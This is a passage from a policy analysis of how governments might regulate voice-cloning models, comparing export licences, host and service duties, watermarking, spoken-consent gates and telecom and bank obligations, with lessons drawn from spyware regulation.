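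A delay only postpones the problem unless people use the time to prepare. Laboratories could train detectors on recordings from the new model, and banks that still accept a customer's voice as proof of identity could switch to another check. A government could make these steps a condition of the waiting period and set a date for the restriction to end unless officials show that the model is still unlike anything already available.

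Making a model harder to get has a less predictable effect. A teenager who wants to prank a teacher may give up if the first link is dead. A fraud gang that pays staff and buys lists of phone numbers will spend an extra afternoon looking for a copy. Organizations with something to lose, such as hospitals, dubbing studios and universities, are the most likely to comply, and they would hesitate to install a copy of unknown origin. Such copies can contain malware, which should discourage careless users of every kind.

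Removing a model from the main websites also makes it harder for the honest majority to find improvements and fixes. Once a model has been public for a week or more, I expect removal to reduce casual misuse a little and organised fraud hardly at all. Officials might still want to remove a file that imitates one named person, because that person suffers each time someone new finds it. A search engine or popular website can greatly reduce the number of visitors, even when copies survive elsewhere.

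Enforcement staff are scarce, too. The EU's members had 415 full-time staff in 2024 to administer controls on more than 1,800 kinds of item. They carried out 1,353 audits and recorded 270 infringements. A rule that covered every modified copy of a voice model would add thousands of exporters for them to oversee, most of them individuals. If the rule covered only the first release of a model with a new ability, they would oversee perhaps a few dozen companies and research groups, which they could identify in advance.

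## Compare the rule with duties on hosts, sellers and users

Governments that worry about commercial spyware now rely less on listing tools. The 2013 entries remain in force, but most of the important measures since 2021 have named particular companies, depended on what sellers know about a customer, limited what governments may buy, or punished officials who spied illegally. Most of these measures have a counterpart for voice cloning, some of them very new. The latest EU deadline for marking synthetic audio passed on 2 December 2026, and a Californian duty on sites that host models starts on 1 January 2027.

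### Sellers who know what the buyer intends

The EU rewrote its export regulation in 2021. Since that September, Article 5 has also covered cyber-surveillance products that are not on the control list. These are products specially designed to watch people covertly by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from computer and telephone systems. An exporter can come to need a licence in two ways:

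1. A national authority tells the exporter that the product is or may be intended for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.
2. The exporter's own checks show that the customer intends such a use. The exporter must then notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

An exporter can therefore need a licence to send a product to one customer but not to another. Officials no longer have to predict which technical features the next product will have. The rule's weakness is that it depends on what the exporter knows, and a company that makes few checks learns little and has nothing to report. Member states may close part of this gap by also requiring a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspicion.

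Article 5 would rarely apply to voice cloning, since a cloning model produces speech and doesn't monitor anyone. A drafter could copy its structure but replace repression with deception. The US Federal Trade Commission proposed something close to this in February 2024, when it had just finished a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. The proposal would have extended the rule to the impersonation of private individuals and made companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, a customer would use for illegal impersonation. That would cover a cloning service that keeps supplying a scam ring. The extension was still a proposal in 2025, but the FTC and state attorneys general can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, which is why the Consumer Federation of America sent them its complaint about Speechify.

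### Naming companies, and taking the names off again

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, on the Entity List. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) quotes the department as saying it did so because foreign governments had used the spyware "to maliciously target" officials, journalists, activists and others. The department later added four Intellexa and Cytrox companies in Greece, Hungary, Ireland and North Macedonia, according to HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List*.

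The Entity List restricts what a company can buy from American suppliers, not what it sells. Treasury sanctions are harsher because they stop Americans from doing almost any business with the people named. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned seven people and several companies linked to Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware. On 30 December 2025 it lifted the sanctions on three of the seven people. The Treasury gave no reason in its press release, but it told Reuters that this was part of a normal administrative process, according to The Hacker News (2025).

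Five senators objected in a letter (Office of Senator Bennet, 2026). They pointed out that Google's security researchers had reported weeks earlier that Intellexa was evading the restrictions and still selling. They described one of the three people as a specialist in setting up offshore companies and another as the true owner of a firm with distribution rights to Predator. In February 2026 the Athens court convicted one of the three.

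In May 2026 NSO was still on the Entity List and was lobbying to get off it. Michigan Public reported that the company had spent close to $8 million on lobbying the US government since 2020 and had made a former ambassador with ties to President Trump its chairman. That spending suggests the listing hurt NSO. Intellexa's continued sales suggest that such measures can still fall well short of closing a business, and the removals show how quickly a change of government can undo them.

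A government could use the same tools against a company that sells impersonation kits, or against the gangs that buy them. Naming a target works when it has suppliers, bank accounts and a reputation, but someone who uploads a voice model under a pseudonym and charges nothing has none of these.

### Buyers, users and victims

Spyware companies sell mostly to governments, so a government can also restrain the trade by limiting its own purchases. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses risks to national security or that foreign governments have used for abuses (White House, *Background Press Call on the President's Executive Order on Commercial Spyware*, 2023). Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* notes that the order doesn't cover spyware that the government makes itself, or purchases by states and cities. The order also lets the agencies judge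 the risk themselves.

The effect of the order has depended on who applies it. Officials paused a $2 million contract between Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the spyware company Paragon in 2024, and the next administration revived it in August 2025. Michigan Public found that the contract closed in January 2026. In April, however, the agency's acting head confirmed that he had approved the use of spyware, without naming the product.

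The equivalent for voice cloning would be a rule that public bodies buy dubbing, narration and call-centre speech only from companies that verify consent. It would not directly affect fraudsters, but it would give hosted services a commercial reason to improve their checks.

Victims and prosecutors have gone after misuse directly. WhatsApp sued NSO for hacking its users, and in October 2025 a judge barred NSO from targeting them again but cut the punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO appealed. In Poland, prosecutors announced on 1 December 2026 that they had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus under the previous government (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*).

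Starks also reports Prime Minister Donald Tusk's allegation that NSO had full access to what Polish agencies collected. NSO has long denied having such access, but Amnesty International concluded from the company's internal documents that NSO operates the delivery infrastructure and monitors customers' systems. If Amnesty is right, Pegasus works more like a hosted service than a downloaded voice model, and NSO could notice misuse and cut off a customer.

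### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to bring governments, companies and campaigners together on commercial hacking tools. Its first product was the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which is voluntary. It includes much of what the earlier disputes had taught:

- Export licences should name a specific end user and a lawful purpose, and officials should weigh the risk of repression.
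- Governments should consider excluding irresponsible vendors from public contracts.
- They should look for ways to impose costs on named people and companies, such as prosecutions, financial restrictions and travel bans.
- They should define legitimate security work, including penetration testing, and share their practices so that vendors have less reason to relocate.

Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. Under them, vendors should vet customers, build in safeguards, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reported that 14 of the 43 governments at the conference endorsed them, including the United States, and that companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Access Now had asked for mandatory kill switches, which would let a vendor disable its product remotely,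 but the guidelines don't require them. Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, quotes Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, on the lack of any mechanism for countries to report what they have done.

Important governments are missing from the Pall Mall Process. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that Israel and India, which host vendors, weren't taking part by July 2026. Spain was absent too. Lawfare noted that the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus, from which QuaDream's products were sold, had not endorsed the code for states. The law professor Fionnuala Ní Aoláin told Panagiotopoulos that the process encourages and anticipates more use of spyware. By contrast, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins on Governance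 of Hacking Tools* raises the concern that the code's language on controls for researchers could lead to restrictive licensing, which would bring back the dispute of 2015.

Voice cloning also has voluntary codes. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies and researchers, runs a framework for synthetic media. One supporter, the voice company Respeecher, described its consent and moderation rules in the group's *How Respeecher enables creative uses of its voice-cloning technology while preventing misuse*. Companies that sign such codes tend to be those that already want to behave well. Governments support the spyware guidelines and have influence as customers and licensing authorities, but nobody has that kind of influence over an anonymous developer.

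### Sites that host models

Anyone may publish an open-weight model, but most people get theirs from a few websites. California is about to regulate those sites. The state passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in October 2025 through the bill AB 853. According to National Law Review, the duties on AI developers started on 2 August 2026, and other duties follow in 2027 and 2028.

According to Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act*, the developers' duties apply to a "covered provider", whose generative AI system is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. The provider must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio its system makes. The disclosure records, among other things, the provider's name, the system and its version, and the time of creation. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as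 far as technically feasible.

From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform must not knowingly offer a generative AI system that doesn't place these disclosures. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that "hosting platform" covers any website or app that lets Californians download a system's source code or weights, free or paid. This definition includes Hugging Face.

Lawyers can read this duty in two ways. The legislature's digest, on CalMatters, describes a ban on systems that don't place disclosures "pursuant to those provisions", and those provisions bind only covered providers. On a narrow reading, a host may keep a voice model from a small company that has no duty to place disclosures. On a broad reading, the host must remove every generative system that doesn't place them, including thousands of modified speech models. The narrow reading would leave out most of the open models discussed here, since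 few small developers have a million monthly users and nobody counts the users of a downloaded file. Drafters elsewhere should specify which models the host's duty covers.

The word "knowingly" means that the host doesn't have to test every upload. It probably also means that the host's duty begins when someone complains, as with copyright notices, so a developer who states on the model page that the model has no watermark is easy to report.

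The act is also hard to reconcile with open licences. A covered provider that finds a licensee has removed the marking function must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Apache 2.0, which covers Qwen3-TTS and VoxCPM2, grants an irrevocable copyright licence. If a model under Apache 2.0 reached a million monthly users, its developer would have to break either the act or the licence.

A duty on hosts still has a practical advantage, because hosts are few, have staff and already remove files that contain malware. The best target is a file that imitates one named person, because a host can recognise it from its title and nobody other than that person needs it.

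### What the EU requires of synthetic audio

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make synthetic audio, images, video and text detectable through a machine-readable mark. It took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market by then until 2 December to comply, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives the same dates and refers companies to guidelines that the European Commission adopted on 20 July. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

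The act exempts much free and open-source software from its other rules, but not from Article 50. An open developer could argue that it has published only a model, and that the duty belongs to whoever builds a working system around it. That argument is weaker when the developer also publishes ready-made code, as Zyphra does with its ten lines of Python.

People who publish a deepfake also have to disclose it, though in an evidently artistic work they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. Respeecher called disclosure in creative work its greatest obstacle, since a spoken warning in the middle of a film ruins the scene. An inaudible mark avoids this problem.

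### How a watermark works

An audio watermark is a faint pattern that one program adds to a recording and another program can find later. AudioSeal, which Meta released in 2024, is a good example of the usual method:

1. The developer trains two neural networks together. One learns to produce a quiet signal to fit any clip, and the other learns to detect that signal. Between the two, the developer damages the clips with noise, filtering and compression, so that the networks settle on a signal that survives.
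2. A speech model generates a new recording.
3. The first network computes the signal for that recording and adds it to the sound wave. The signal can carry a 16-bit message, which has 65,536 possible values and could identify the version of the model.
4. Later, someone runs the detector on a suspect recording. It estimates, for each tiny slice of the sound, whether the mark is present, so it can find two cloned sentences inside a longer genuine interview.

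In a hosted service, the first three steps happen on the provider's computers, and the customer receives only marked audio. A customer can try to remove the mark by distorting the file, but the provider may have kept a record of the request.

The mark is easier to remove from a downloaded model. Resemble AI's Chatterbox marks all its output, but the marking is a separate step in the published code, and a user who can edit a text file can delete it. Developers can make removal harder by training the model on marked recordings, so that its own output carries the pattern. Meta researchers tried this with a music model and still detected the mark in more than 75% of its output after further training, with one false alarm per thousand genuine clips. But a fraudster can also choose one of the many models without a mark.

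Suppose a phone company could check 100,000 calls, and ten of them used a voice with such a mark. At those rates the detector would flag seven or eight of the ten, along with about 100 calls without the mark. About 93% of its warnings would be wrong, and people would learn to ignore them. The mark is more useful after the event, when an investigator or a broadcaster already has one suspicious recording and wants to know where it came from. If the detector finds nothing, the recording may be genuine or may come from an unmarked model.

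### How a spoken-consent gate works

A watermark identifies a clone after someone has made it. A consent gate is supposed to stop people from making it without permission. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes one and provides working code:

1. A language model writes two fresh sentences. The first gives consent and names the cloning model. The second is about some everyday subject such as the weather, and is there to supply a variety of sounds.
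2. The speaker reads them aloud into a microphone. Hugging Face recommends refusing uploaded files.
3. A speech-recognition program transcribes the recording.
4. The system compares the transcript with the sentences it asked for. If they match, it unlocks the cloning model.
5. The cloning model uses that same recording as its sample of the voice.

In the last step, the consent recording also serves as the voice sample, so a fraudster who reads the sentences himself gets a clone of his own voice. The sentences are new each time, so an old interview with the victim won't contain them. The gate would have stopped the method that worked on Resemble AI in the Consumer Reports test, where the testers played existing audio.

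Hugging Face admits that a user could generate the required sentences with another speech model, as a reader also pointed out under the post. Any open-weight model in the earlier table could do this from a few seconds of the victim's speech. Several ungated models are free to download, so a gate on a hosted service does little to stop a fraudster who can get one, though it still stops users who won't make that effort. Hugging Face suggests further checks, such as looking for signs of live recording.

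A variant of the gate accepts other recordings once the speaker has consented, which helps people who want to use old recordings of better quality. But unless the system also checks that the voice in those recordings matches the voice that gave consent, one person could consent and the model could copy someone else's voice.

The gate hardly matters on a downloaded model, because it is a separate piece of code in front of the cloning model, and a user can leave it out and call the model directly. It may still help honest developers who build an app on open weights and want a record that each speaker agreed.

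### Phone companies and banks

A fraudulent call has to travel over a phone network, and the money usually leaves through a bank. Duties on phone companies and banks apply whichever software produced the voice, and even if a human actor spoke.

In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids most calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024, weeks after the Biden robocall, that cloned voices count as artificial. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully.

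Carriers must also help to verify phone numbers. The carrier where a call begins attaches a digital signature that shows whether it has high, middle or low confidence that the caller may use the number displayed. The carrier that delivers the call checks the signature and can label or block suspicious calls. The system never examines the voice, and it depends on the first carrier's honesty. Lingo Telecom gave the Biden robocalls the highest rating, although they displayed the number of a local Democratic organiser who had nothing to do with them. Lingo paid $1 million to settle with the FCC and agreed to check its customers more carefully.

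Banks have stronger duties in Britain than in the United States. Since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money by bank transfer, up to £85,000 a case, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. Either bank therefore loses money if it ignores a suspicious payment. American law mainly protects customers against transfers they didn't authorise, so a grandmother who sends the money herself because she believes her grandson is in jail usually has no claim.

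These duties apply whatever tool is used, so most of the small shares in the earlier marginal-risk formula don't reduce their effect. In that invented example, a rule on open models averted 60 of 1,000 frauds, while a bank check that stopped one payment in ten would avert 100. Such checks also mean more questions and delays for honest customers. British banks may now hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours, which can delay a purchase such as a car.

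### Five options compared

The table compares the options as ways to reduce harm from cloned voices. The last column shows whether a government could reverse each one if it proved to be a mistake.

| Option | Who can comply | What it misses | Cost to legitimate users | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Companies with lawyers and identified customers | Domestic misuse, published files (if exempt) and developers in other countries | High for detector laboratories, small developers and volunteers | One country's order, quickly; a Wassenaar entry took 21 months to correct |
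| Ban on tools by purpose | Nearly every developer, by not building or advertising such tools | General cloning models, and kits under a harmless label | Low, if detector laboratories have an exemption | Yes, by changing the law |
| Host duty | A few large sites | Small or foreign sites, private sharing and saved copies | Moderate, because cautious hosts may remove too much | Yes, and the site can restore the files |
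| Service duty | Companies that run the model themselves | Everyone who downloads a model | Low for most, but serious for patients who can't record consent | Yes, by changing the service |
| Punishment of misuse | Everyone | Callers whom nobody identifies or can arrest | Very low, unless a vague law scares off satirists | The law, yes; time in prison, no |

The EU has just banned some AI systems based on their purpose. The Digital Omnibus prohibits systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child abuse, and the grace period ended on 2 December 2026. The ban works because hardly anybody has a good reason to want such a tool. A ban on voice fraud kits would be similar, and the tool clauses in the ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act already use purpose as a test. General cloning models would fall outside such a ban, for the reasons given when sorting the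 eight systems.

A duty on voice-cloning services is the easiest place to start, since the companies are identifiable and some of them only asked customers to tick a box. Some fraudsters would then switch to downloaded models, which would leave more fraud for a duty on hosts to prevent. An export licence compares badly on every measure, except when a company sells a custom system to a foreign security service, where a licence remains the natural choice.

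The burdens fall on different people, which a table tends to hide. A hosted service can add the cost of consent checks to its subscription prices. A volunteer who adapts a model to Welsh has to spend her evenings applying for an export licence, and she is the most likely to give up.

### When the caller is abroad or unknown

Many people would object that punishment comes too late. The gang may be in another country under another name, and the money will be gone before the victim phones the police. A reader of Hugging Face's post raised the same problem about a caller in one country who clones the voice of someone in another.

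The objection is right about the individual victim, since arresting a caller rarely brings the money back and police seldom open an international case over a loss of $9,000. But an export control does no better against criminals abroad. A gang in Southeast Asia can download a Chinese model without an American or European licence, and most of the models it might want are already public.

Duties on companies can also hinder a foreign gang, which needs a local carrier to bring the call into the country and local accounts to receive the money, and may prefer a hosted service for the voice. A government can order those companies to act before the victim loses money. British reimbursement rules repay victims even if nobody finds the caller.

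Prosecutors can sometimes reach the organisers as well. In October 2025 the US Justice Department charged Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian business group, over compounds where trafficked workers ran investment scams, and moved to seize bitcoin then worth about $15 billion. That equals about 70% of the losses Americans reported to the FBI for 2025, though the money had built up over years. Gangs of this kind could easily use cloned voices, though this case wasn't about them. In March 2026 Executive Order 14390 directed a government-wide campaign against online fraud. A presidential memorandum that summer added to it by giving private companies a part in disrupting criminal networks, according to Mayer Brown (2026). It is too early to tell whether the campaign will reduce the number of scam calls.

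Elections are the hardest case for a policy that relies on punishment. The Biden robocall went out two days before the New Hampshire primary. Investigators found those responsible within weeks, the FCC fined Steven Kramer, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of the state's criminal charges. All of this happened after the vote, even though nobody involved was abroad or hard to find. Only the carrier could have stopped the calls before people voted.
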